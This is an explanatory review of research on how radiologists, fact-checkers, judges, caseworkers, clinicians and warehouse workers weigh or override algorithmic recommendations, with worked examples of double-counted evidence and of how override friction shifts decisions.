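In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists judge chest X-rays. Sometimes the radiologists saw only the image, and sometimes they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI system's estimated probabilities of disease, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' judgements with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

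By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet its predictions did not improve their average performance, although they moved their estimates towards it. They did better with the AI when it was highly confident and worse when it was uncertain. They had good reason not to defer to it completely, because the clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved their judgements.

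Agarwal and colleagues then compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who combines all the evidence by the rules of probability. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own information. They also treated the two as independent, although both came partly from the same X-ray.

AI sometimes made them worse, and the second mistake has to be the cause. Someone who makes the first mistake moves in the right direction but not far enough, so they gain less than they could have but don't lose.

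In a separate experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) paid people online to judge whether statements were true or false, sometimes showing them GPT-4o's probability that a statement was true. If the AI's probabilities match how often it is right, someone who always agrees when it gives a 95% chance that a statement is true will be right 95% of the time. When the AI was similarly confident, participants did significantly worse than if they had always agreed with it.

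They also put less effort into those cases. People can lean on an AI and still give its output too little weight. For example, someone can skip the search because the AI seems confident, form a quick impression anyway, and then trust that impression over the AI's output. In this experiment, overrating their own information did more damage than the loss of effort, which only slightly reduced the quality of that information.

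In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a member of the team said people may rely too little on AI either because they overestimate their own knowledge or because they underestimate the AI. The fact-checkers almost entirely did the former, whereas the radiologists underestimated the AI. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on how people use AI recommendations, also found that people gave the AI less weight when they were more confident in their own first view. Evidence of a system's accuracy might persuade the radiologists, but would probably do less to persuade people who overestimate their own knowledge.

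The lowest estimate of trust comes from *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which analyses an existing experiment. Online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then after seeing a response from one of two AI models. Across 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers, accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4%. Even so, the researchers estimate that workers gave the AI's information only 28.5% of the weight a perfectly rational person would have given it.

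The weight of about a quarter applies to the strength of the evidence, not to how often workers followed the AI. When they disagreed with GPT-4o, the stronger of the two models, they switched to its answer in 70% of cases. If the AI's answer deserves odds of 81 to 1, someone who gives it a quarter of the proper weight treats it as 3 to 1, because 3 is the fourth root of 81. A worker who favours their own answer by 2 to 1 will still switch, but one who favours it by 4 to 1 will not, although both should.

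This may not all be mistrust. The researchers measured the AI's reliability on each question by having it answer up to 50 times, but a worker saw only one response and could not know how often the model got that question right. Workers could also judge the response by its reasoning, which the reliability estimate leaves out.

How much low trust hurt accuracy depended on the model. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, just below the 88.4% that GPT-4o achieved alone. With Llama-3.1-8b, a weaker model, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers, probably because the workers could spot bad reasoning in the AI's response.

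Both models are now old, and under-reliance does more harm as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o in their fact-checking task, even the best division of work between people and AI would be barely more accurate than the AI alone.

### Counting the same evidence twice

A numerical example shows the radiologists' second mistake. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have pneumonia or not, and the X-ray shows a shadow that is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without. The odds of pneumonia on that evidence alone are 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. But the patient also has no fever and normal blood tests, a combination that is five times as common in patients without pneumonia. If the two pieces of evidence are otherwise unrelated, the radiologist can multiply 3 by 1/5 to get odds of 3 to 5, or a 37.5%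 chance, so the patient probably doesn't have pneumonia.

An AI system that has seen only the X-ray then reports a 75% chance of pneumonia because of the same shadow. The radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 37.5%. A radiologist who treats the AI as an independent second opinion will instead multiply the odds by 3 again, which gives 9 to 5, or 64%. Although the AI's report was reasonable, the radiologist now changes a correct diagnosis to a wrong diagnosis of pneumonia, having counted the shadow twice and the blood tests once.

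If the AI had based its 75% on separate evidence, such as a faint pattern the radiologist had missed, 64% would have been the correct conclusion. The table shows what happens in each case if the radiologist gives the AI's evidence full, half or a quarter weight.

| Basis of the AI's 75% | Correct probability | Full weight | Half weight | Quarter weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The same shadow | 37.5% | 64% | 51% | 44% |
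| Separate evidence | 64% | 64% | 51% | 44% |

When the radiologist and the AI share evidence, giving the AI a quarter weight keeps the radiologist on the right side of 50%, while full weight does not. The reverse is true when their evidence is separate. This is why Kong and colleagues argue that some mistrust can protect people. In their model, a worker who fully trusts the AI and doesn't account for shared evidence can be worse off with a weak AI than with none, once the worker already has more than half of the AI's evidence. If the worker gives the AI only 0.285 of the proper weight, that risk begins when they have about 86% of its evidence.

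The researchers estimated that the online workers already had only about 7% of GPT-4o's evidence and 13% of Llama's, so counting the same evidence twice was probably a minor problem for them. A radiologist and an AI looking at the same X-ray are likely to share far more evidence.

### Why average trust is a poor target

On one measure, the pathologists moved 51% of the way towards the AI's prediction, which is close to the common rule of thumb that a person should move about halfway towards good, independent advice. But they also moved towards bad predictions, though less strongly, and the average includes the 38 harmful switches.

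Radiologists have likewise trusted AI both too much and too little. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. When later suggestions were wrong, even the very experienced readers rated only 45.5% of the mammograms correctly, compared with 82.3% when the suggestions were right. The 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays gave their AI too little weight. The two groups had different tasks and different reasons to believe the system, so neither result shows how much radiologists in general trust AI.

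Two reviewers can also agree with an AI equally often but differ widely in accuracy. Suppose each initially disagrees with an AI on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right in 70 of them. The first reviewer switches to the AI's answer in exactly those 70 and makes no mistakes. The second also switches in 70 cases, but picks them at random. On average, the second reviewer will accept 21 of the 30 wrong outputs, reject 21 of the 70 right ones, and make 58 correct decisions.

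An employer who looked only at how often each reviewer deferred to the AI would think them equally good. If the employer told the second reviewer to trust the AI more, and that reviewer then deferred every time, the reviewer would get 70 cases right instead of 58 but would approve all 30 wrong outputs. The same instruction could only make the first reviewer worse.

The second reviewer needs a way to tell the 30 cases from the 70. The AI's stated confidence can help if it is accurate, and so can knowing whether the AI has seen the same evidence as the reviewer. When Agarwal and colleagues used their results to work out who should decide each X-ray, they assigned most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who never saw its prediction. They calculated that many more cases would go to radiologists with AI assistance if the radiologists could correctly combine the AI's prediction with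 their own assessment.

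## How often do workers override these systems on the job, and are they right to?

Reported override rates in real workplaces range from about 5% to more than half. Unlike the researchers who ran those experiments, courts and child-welfare offices have no list of correct answers to check these decisions against. They have a log, and sometimes they learn months or years later how a case turned out.

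| System | Period | Who could override | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Child-welfare risk flags, Allegheny County, US | August 2016 to December 2017 | Hotline workers, with a supervisor's approval | 34% |
| VioGén, domestic violence risk, Spain | A 2014 study | Police officers, upwards only | About 5% |
| RisCanvi, prisoners' risk, Catalonia | An official's estimate, around 2020 | About 100 staff "validators" | 5% or less |
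| Drug alerts in American outpatient clinics | 2009 to 2011 | Prescribing clinicians | 53% |
| Packing instructions at Alibaba, China | A study published in 2022 | Warehouse workers | 5.8% |

These figures all predate 2025 and don't measure the same thing. For example, the Allegheny rate covers only the calls the tool flagged most strongly, while the VioGén rate covers risk assessments of every level.

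### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a hotline worker decides whether to "screen in" the call, which sends a social worker to investigate, or to screen it out. In August 2016 the county began showing these workers a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from records such as earlier welfare cases and criminal history. If the score for the risk that a child would be removed from home reached 18, the system labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", though a worker could still screen it out if a supervisor agreed.

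The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros, so workers had seen some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and families already under investigation, because workers had no choice about those. The remaining 11,802 reports came from before and after the tool's introduction.

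Workers overrode 34% of the mandatory flags they saw, and 43% of those shown by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they ordered an investigation for almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. When the correct score would have triggered the mandatory flag, workers were about equally likely to order an investigation whatever score they saw.

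The investigations suggest that many of these decisions were good. Among the families they visited with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers could catch the fault because they still had the caller's account and could open the county's records, which still held the correct information. They had also learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both the access to other information and the earlier experience helped, but they could not test this with past data. They ask whether people hired after the tool was introduced would do as well.

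Some of the wrongly flagged families would have deserved a visit anyway, since workers screened in about 45% of all calls. Accepting a wrong flag, as workers did 57% of the time, was therefore not always a mistake. Some recalculated scores also differed from the displayed ones because the records had changed since the call, for instance when someone identified a different adult as the perpetrator. If an investigation led to the change, the "correct" score partly reflects the worker's decision to investigate. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect that these changes affected the scores less than the zeros did.

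### The outcome nobody sees

A hotline worker who screens out a call may never learn whether the child was in danger. This is the selective labels problem: the decision determines which cases get a label, meaning a known outcome to check a prediction against.

Bail decisions show how lopsided the evidence becomes. An American judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. In many courts, an algorithm first estimates the risk that the defendant will miss a hearing or commit another crime.

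| Algorithm recommends | Judge decides | Does the court learn how the defendant behaves when free? |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | Yes |
| Release | Detain (override) | No |
| Detain | Release (override) | Yes |
| Detain | Detain | No |

If a judge overrides the algorithm to release someone, a new crime can show that the override was a mistake. But no later event can show that someone detained by an override would have behaved well, so a court that judged its overrides by known outcomes would see only the failures of the lenient ones.

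When courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, economists can estimate how some jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 600, of whom 60 miss a hearing or commit a crime. The lenient judge releases 800, of whom 110 do. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would have released, the extra 200 people account for the extra 50 failures. This gives an estimated failure rate of 25% for defendants whom only the strict judge would jail. Neither judge would release the remaining 200, so researchers have to extrapolate their failure rate from many judges of differing strictness or settle for a range.

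*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) developed methods for measuring the value of overrides when outcomes are missing in this way. It used decisions from one US city, beginning in October 2016, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, according to the 2023 paper.

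These judges resemble the hypothetical reviewer who switched to the AI's answer in the right number of cases but picked those cases at random. On this evidence, banning overrides would make most judges more accurate, but it would also prevent the best overrides. However, accuracy here is measured by misconduct before trial, and judges may have had other reasons for their decisions, such as a defendant's job or children.

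Judges may also change how often they override without getting better at it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same three economists, examined judges who faced competitive elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Soon afterwards they returned to their usual practice, and misconduct rates hardly changed. The log alone would show the judges' agreement with the algorithm rising and falling, but not that an election was responsible.

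The hotline workers and the judges had different tasks, which helps explain why the workers succeeded and the judges failed. In Allegheny, part of the tool's input was faulty, and the workers could see the correct facts. The judges were trying to improve on a working tool's predictions, using whatever else they noticed about the defendant. The Allegheny evidence is a good reason to let people override a system that may malfunction, but a weak reason to expect them to predict better than one that works.

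Workers may not learn how often their own overrides are right. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a theoretical analysis by de Véricourt and Gurkan, which shows that people who supervise a machine can remain permanently unsure whether it is better than they are, because they verify its advice selectively and experiment too little. For instance, a judge who always detains people with a certain profile will never see the evidence that would change this habit.

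### Two Spanish tools and the number 95

A police officer using VioGén fills in a questionnaire about a reported case of domestic violence. The software then assigns one of five risk levels, which determines how the police protect the woman. The 95% agreement rate comes from a 2014 study, according to *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, an article by AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions.

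Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, the external audit that reported the same rate, relied on limited data about the system, according to The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022). Officials later also told the New York Times that the rate was about 95%, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. They may have made a new count or repeated the old one, so the three reports can't be counted as separate measurements.

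The remaining 5% covers disagreement in only one direction. According to *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (Martínez Cristóbal, 2026), officers could raise a risk level but never lower it, and raising it meant writing an additional report. An officer who thought a score was too high would therefore be counted in the 95%, along with those who agreed.

It is also hard to tell whether the overrides were right, because an override can change the outcome. Suppose an officer raises a woman's risk from low to high, the police start patrolling her street, and no attack follows. The officer may have been too cautious, or the patrols may have prevented an attack. *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), a report by a team at two Valencian universities, makes the same point about VioGén's own high scores. Many were not followed by an attack, but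 police protection probably explains some of that.

The evidence about low scores is better, because the women who received them got the least protection. Interior Ministry figures reported by the New York Times show that about 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk later reported further harm. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had received one of those two ratings. Officers would have been right to raise these scores, but they may have had no sign of the danger at the time. Martínez Garay urges caution about criticizing the tool for the killings it missed, because killings are so rare that no tool can catch them all without an enormous number of false alarms.

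Police still use VioGén, but the 95% figure comes from an earlier version. The Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory (2025) describes a second version, VioGén-2, in operation since October 2024, with a new protocol in force from 1 July 2025. An override rate measured under the old questionnaire is therefore a poor guide to what officers do now.

RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons have used since 2009, estimates whether a prisoner will reoffend, break the terms of a leave, or harm themselves or others. Staff enter information from interviews and files, the software proposes a risk level, and about 100 validators decide whether the level fits the information. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, one official in the Catalan justice department estimated in an interview that the validators' level matched the algorithm's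 in at least 95% of cases. That figure covers agreement on the risk level, not decisions about leave or parole.

Treatment boards in each prison decide on prisoners' leave and how strict their regimes are, although judges or the prison administration must approve many of these decisions. Pedrosa (2025), in *Las Juntas de Tratamiento en prisión*, counted 6,645 decisions on regimes and about 38,700 on leave across Catalonia in 2023, or roughly 872 a week in total, and questioned whether boards could discuss so many cases in depth. This caseload is a reason to suspect hurried agreement somewhere in the process, but the figures don't measure how often anyone departed from RisCanvi's advice.

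Selective labels again make it hard to check the validators' decisions against later events. *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit by the data company Dribia, tracked whether people who left prison in 2015 had reoffended by 2020. It did not include offences committed during leave or conditional release, because collecting that data was technically difficult. Yet leave and early release are among the main decisions RisCanvi informs. If a validator raised a prisoner's risk level and the board then refused leave, nobody can know what the prisoner would have done outside. The audit's data would also miss any crime committed on leave by a prisoner whose risk level a validator had lowered.

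Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied RisCanvi, reports that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. If they are equally accurate on average, a validator's general experience is not enough to justify an override, but an override can still help when the validator knows something the questionnaire leaves out. Martínez Cristóbal describes RisCanvi as still in use in 2026.

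### Drug alerts, prices and boxes

Hospital and clinic software warns clinicians about allergies, duplicate prescriptions, drug interactions, and doses that may be too high. In many systems these alerts follow fixed rules, and clinicians have overridden many of them for decades. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts in the studies it covered.

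*Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) examined about 157,000 alerts from American outpatient clinics. Clinicians overrode 53% of them. The researchers also checked a sample of overrides against patients' charts and judged 53% of these appropriate, coincidentally the same percentage.

Reading the charts avoids part of the selective labels problem, because the reviewer judges whether the override made sense on the information available, not what happened to the patient. A doctor who prescribes a drug despite a kidney warning may have been careless even if the patient comes to no harm. However, the answer depends on the reviewer's standards. Alerts of this type are still common in electronic prescribing, but the rates from these clinics are about 15 years old, and hospitals may have removed or rewritten the worst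 alerts since then.

Even with sales figures, it is hard to tell whether retail managers are right to override price recommendations. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca studied managers who received such recommendations for clearance sales at the fashion chain Zara. According to Qi and Wang's summary of the study, managers did not always follow recommendations meant to maximise revenue, because they did not trust the tool. If a manager rejects a recommended price of €50 for a coat and charges €40, the sales figures show only how many coats sold at €40. Judging whether the manager lost money requires an estimate of sales at €50, which may come from the same kind of demand model the manager distrusted.

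Warehouse workers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba received instructions from software on which box to use for each order and how to arrange the goods in it. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Some saw a better arrangement than the software's, while others found the instructions too awkward to carry out. Overall, the departures slowed packing.

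The researchers then built a version of the software that predicted when workers would switch to a larger box and changed the instruction in advance. They assigned orders at random to the old or the new version. Among packages for which the new version predicted a switch, switches to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and packing time fell by 4.5%. Workers had been rejecting nearly a third of the boxes in this group, even though the override rate across the warehouse was low. Random assignment let the researchers compare the two versions without guessing what would have happened otherwise, but a court could hardly release defendants at random to make the same kind of comparison.

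Qi and Wang cite a 2026 report by WalkMe, a software firm, in which 54% of workers said they had bypassed AI tools and done a task by hand in the previous month. That figure includes people who never asked for an output, so it measures avoidance of AI, which is broader than overriding it. We can infer little from it about how workers would have judged the AI's answers.

### How to read an override rate

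In the American immigration service, a low override rate was a warning sign. Its officers used a risk assessment tool that recommended whether to detain or release people facing deportation. In June 2017 the tool stopped recommending release, so it recommended detention much more often. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, officers became only slightly more likely to override detention recommendations, and supervisors became more likely to reverse officers' decisions to release.

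In a hypothetical example, the tool at first recommends detention for 800 of every 1,000 people and release for 200, and officers override 40 (5%) of the detention recommendations. After the change, it recommends detention for all 1,000. If officers still thought the 200 should be released, they would now override 240 recommendations, or 24%. A rate that stayed near 5% would mean the officers had mostly been following the tool, since their view of those 200 people is unlikely to have changed when the tool did.

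Before June 2017, though, the same low override rate would have been consistent with a good tool and attentive officers. At Alibaba, few overrides were a good sign because departing from the instructions tended to slow the work. The immigration figures were informative because the tool changed suddenly, and independent reviewers should have reacted to the change.

High override rates are just as ambiguous. In the American clinics, clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often, but Nanji and colleagues judged the overrides mostly justified for one type and mostly unjustified for the other.

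| Alert | Override rate | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 1,000 alerts |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% | About 60 |
| Poor kidney function | 78% | 12% | About 690 |

Clinicians seem to have been right to dismiss most of the allergy alerts. These alerts can appear because of a mild reaction years ago or an allergy entered by mistake, so the remedy is to improve the alerts or the allergy records. But clinicians should usually have followed the kidney alerts they overrode. A hospital that saw only the two override rates, both nearly 80%, might wrongly treat both types of alert the same way, either by switching them off or by ordering staff to obey them.

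An override rate is more useful when an organisation also has an independent estimate of how often the system is wrong. If a test on known cases shows that a system is wrong 10% of the time, and staff override 5% of its outputs, they must be letting through at least half of its errors, even if every override is correct. The first example, with the invented reviewer, used these rates, so this check would have exposed the problem. The check works for a misread figure or a wrong drug dose, but less well for risk scores, because a 20% risk of reoffending can be the right score for a prisoner who doesn't reoffend.

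Override rates are easier to interpret if we also know what people would have decided without the recommendation. Before Allegheny introduced its tool, hotline workers already screened in 58% of the calls that would have qualified for the mandatory label. Afterwards they screened in 71%. Most of the agreement would therefore have occurred anyway, and the tool seems to have caused a net change in roughly 13 of every 100 such decisions. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. A log would record all these lenient decisions as agreement with the algorithm, including those where the judge would otherwise have decided differently.

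## What changes when overriding takes more effort than accepting?

A reviewer who suspects an output is wrong can make two mistakes, accepting a wrong output or overriding a right one. Suppose the first loses the organisation 10 units and the second loses it 4, and let p be the chance that the output is wrong. The average loss is then 10p from accepting and 4(1 − p) from overriding. Accepting loses less when 10p is below 4(1 − p), which is when p is below about 0.29. Above that, the reviewer should override even if the output is probably right, because accepting a wrong output loses 2.5 times as much as overriding a right one.

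Now suppose that each override also takes 3 units of effort from the reviewer, who has to type, explain and wait for a signature. The reviewer then compares 10p with 4(1 − p) + 3, and the limit rises to 0.5.

| Chance that the output is wrong | Cost of accepting | Cost of overriding | Cost of overriding, with the reviewer's own 3 | Reviewer's choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 20% | 2.0 | 3.2 | 6.2 | Accept, with or without the extra cost |
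| 40% | 4.0 | 2.4 | 5.4 | Override without it, accept with it |
| 60% | 6.0 | 1.6 | 4.6 | Override, with or without it |

If 100 outputs each have a 40% chance of being wrong, a reviewer who accepts them all lets through about 40 errors. The organisation then loses 400 units, compared with 240 if the reviewer had overridden them all. The log records all 100 as agreements, as it does every case between the two limits unless the reviewer has a third option, such as referral.

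The example assumes that reviewers care about the organisation's losses as much as their own. An employee who feels only a tenth of those losses, but still loses the full 3 units by overriding, will accept even an output they know is wrong, because they lose only 1 unit by accepting it.

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar result for the effort of checking. In its model, a person either accepts the AI's answer or works out their own, and receives a reward if the final answer is right and a penalty if it is wrong. The person does best to accept whenever the AI's chance of being right is at least their own chance minus a margin, which is the effort divided by the sum of the reward and the penalty. If the reward and penalty are 1 each and the effort is 0.2, the margin is 0.1. Someone who would be right 85% of the time should then accept the answer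 of an AI that is right only 76% of the time, and so relies on the AI too much even though they are fully informed and perfectly rational.

In this model, someone who skips the effort of checking never finds out whether the output was wrong. The reviewer in the first example already has a doubt but avoids the trouble of acting on it. More time or a better reward for checking may help the person who didn't check, but someone who has already found a problem needs an easier way to object.

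Holstein and colleagues tested whether different pay would change the choice. They gave 180 people five minutes to identify 30 distorted images with an AI's advice, for a maximum of £1.80 each. One group earned 6 pence for each right answer, however they reached it. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen to solve the image themselves. The last group earned 3 pence, plus a bonus of 6 pence for solving images on which the AI's confidence was low. This targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved the final answers. The flat 3-pence bonus also applied to images where the AI was more likely than the person to be right, and it led people to pursue the extra money at the expense of accuracy.

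### Typing in the right answer

The greenhouse gas experiment by Beck and colleagues tested what happens when the extra effort falls only on people who disagree. Each participant checked ten figures against the companies' tables. The researchers had prepared the supposed AI figures themselves, so they could control which were wrong. They varied three conditions at random, which produced eight groups:

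- whether people who marked a figure as incorrect also had to type the correct value;
- whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong;
- whether the most accurate 10% of participants would receive a bonus of £0.75, on top of a fee of £1.95.

The researchers measured performance on the other seven figures, four of which were wrong. People who had to type a correction marked fewer figures as incorrect. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. When the researchers adjusted for factors such as age, attitudes to AI and time spent on the task, accuracy did not differ, but people who had to type a correction still made fewer corrections and overcorrected less.

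The abstract mentions only the harm, that requiring corrections reduced people's engagement and made them more likely to accept wrong suggestions. The revised abstract that Beck and colleagues published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026 also leaves out the fall in overcorrection. The full results look more like a trade-off. Making "incorrect" take more effort discouraged people from choosing it, both when they would have been right and when they would have been wrong. Someone who read only the abstract would probably conclude that the typing made people worse at the task.

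Having to type the correct value may also have prevented some mistakes by making people look at the table again. Someone searching for that value may find that the AI's figure was right. The accuracy results alone can't show whether people kept the AI's figure because they had rechecked it or because they wanted to avoid work.

Overall accuracy also gives equal weight to missed errors and needless rejections. If, over 700 answers, the typing requirement led to 12 more missed errors and 26 fewer needless rejections, accuracy would rise by two percentage points. But at the costs in the first example, the extra missed errors would cost 120 units and the avoided rejections would save only 104. If the system had been wrong in one case in ten instead of four in seven, the same changes in the two error rates would have saved far more than they cost. An employer therefore can't judge an extra step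 without knowing how often the system is wrong and what each kind of mistake costs.

Neither the bonus nor the early errors made a meaningful difference. People who had just seen three wrong figures judged the later ones much as others did. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, or that people were already doing their best at a difficult task. The types of error participants caught fit the last explanation, since a bonus does little to help someone who doesn't know the reporting rules. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding those rules.

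Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants completed a survey about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographic characteristics. The researchers did not assign attitudes, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than the typing result. The task also favoured sceptics, since most of the figures that counted were wrong. With a system that is usually right, people who readily reject its outputs would have fewer errors to find and would make more needless changes.

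Where the drop in corrections is a problem, Beck and colleagues recommend having one group of people judge the figures and another correct the ones the first group flags. Flagging an error then takes no more work than accepting the figure. This would also help reviewers who can see that a figure is wrong but can't work out the right one. If the form requires a correct value, they have to either invent one or press "correct" on a figure they know is wrong.

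### An alert that blocks the order

Hospitals have tried much stronger barriers than a text box. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, distinguishes between soft stops, which usually only require the clinician to acknowledge a warning, and hard stops, which block the order. Some hard stops let the clinician continue after a substantial extra step, such as consulting a pharmacist.

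Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a barrier of this kind in a trial published in 2010. Its alert used a fixed rule, not AI. It appeared when a clinician ordered both warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that raises the risk of bleeding in patients on warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, the software blocked the order unless the clinician certified by a "deliberately inconvenient method" that the patient needed both drugs. Strom called this combination one of the very few drug interactions that research had shown to matter, so it was a good candidate for a strong barrier.

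The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two hospitals to the new alert or to usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. They counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

| | New alert | Usual practice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Alerts | 194 | 148 |
| Clinician did not reorder the drug | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |

The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months because four patients in the new alert's group had waited too long for a drug they needed, warfarin for two of them and the antibiotic for the other two. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the new alert was so obviously effective that leaving some patients without it would be unethical.

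Penn Medicine reported that the delays had not harmed any of the four patients, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that "putting it in place actually hurt people". Comparing the four delays with the 111 abandoned orders doesn't show whether the alert did more good than harm, because the main result counts orders rather than episodes of bleeding prevented. It also counts an abandoned order as a success whether the doctor reconsidered or still wanted the drug but had no time for the certification.

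At the time of Penn Medicine's announcement, pharmacists at its two hospitals called clinicians who ordered both drugs to discuss whether to change the prescription. About 300 patients a year still received both, which Strom said was sometimes justified, for example in patients with HIV. In a call, the clinician can explain such a reason without first getting past a barrier. But the trial suggests that calling stops far fewer orders, so it probably lets through more of the dangerous ones.

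The trial does not rule out hard stops. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that randomised trials supported only alerts that interrupt the clinician. Another review, reported by TechTarget, concludes that hard stops can be useful if hospitals check carefully for harm. In one study it covered, clinicians probably accepted the hard stops because they were rare.

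### Giving a reason

Asking for a reason is a milder barrier, and the reason might help someone else judge the override. A Kentucky law that took effect in June 2011 recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Judges already received the risk levels, and the method of calculating them didn't change. Judges now had to give a reason to depart from the recommendation. Albright, building on Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of the reform, reports that this could be as simple as saying "flight risk" to a court officer by phone.

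Albright compared cases with a recommendation to high-risk cases, which had none, before and after the law. In the March 2024 version, Albright estimates that the recommendation made lenient decisions about 50% more common. In another version, the estimate is 30–40% for borderline cases. Across all low- and moderate-risk cases, the increase was 10–15 percentage points. The new recommendation and the duty to give a reason took effect together, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of having to give a reason.

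A few words on the telephone can't have deterred judges much. The recommendation applied to 90% of cases, but before the law judges had been lenient in only 32% of all cases. Even after the estimated increase in leniency, they must still have overridden the recommendation in roughly half of the cases it covered. Albright suggests that the judges who did follow it may have done so because it gave them protection from blame if a released defendant went on to commit a crime.

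Such a short reason also reveals little about the override. Judges in places with more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendations, so Black defendants benefited less than white defendants with the same risk score. If every judge who overrode had said "flight risk", nobody could have detected this pattern from the reasons alone. A fuller explanation would reveal more but take more effort, so more judges might follow a recommendation they disagreed with.

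A written reason can also hurt the reviewer later, if someone uses it as evidence against them. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models this type of delayed penalty. Its decision-maker suffers an extra loss, for example from an audit, only if they take a risk against the algorithm's advice and it turns out badly.

In the example at the start of this section, suppose the extra 3 units apply only when an override turns out to be a mistake. The reviewer will then accept while 10p is below 7(1 − p), or up to a p of about 0.41, compared with 0.5 when the 3 units apply to every override. A reviewer who is certain of an error has no reason to fear an audit that penalizes only mistaken overrides, but still has to fill in a form required for every override.

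### Where to put the effort

The case for making overrides harder is that people often reject good advice. Many of the bail judges did, and so did clinicians in most of their overrides of kidney alerts. An extra step would prevent many of these mistakes. But most overrides of allergy alerts were justified, so the same step would mostly obstruct sound decisions.

In the cost example, the barrier leads the reviewer to accept outputs that they think have a 29–50% chance of being wrong. If the reviewer's estimates are accurate, accepting those outputs harms the organisation. But if the reviewer is too suspicious, and only 15% of them are wrong, the barrier helps. Whether it does more good than harm therefore depends on how often these outputs are actually wrong.

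A barrier to overriding makes the record less informative, even if it improves decisions. After an employer adds a compulsory comment box, the override rate may fall because reviewers have stopped reporting their doubts, and a manager may mistake this for an improvement in the system. The employer could check for this by giving the comment box to a random half of the reviewers, as Beck and colleagues did with the typing requirement. Any difference in override rates would show how many overrides the box discourages. Rechecking a sample of acceptances from both groups would show whether those overrides would have been right.

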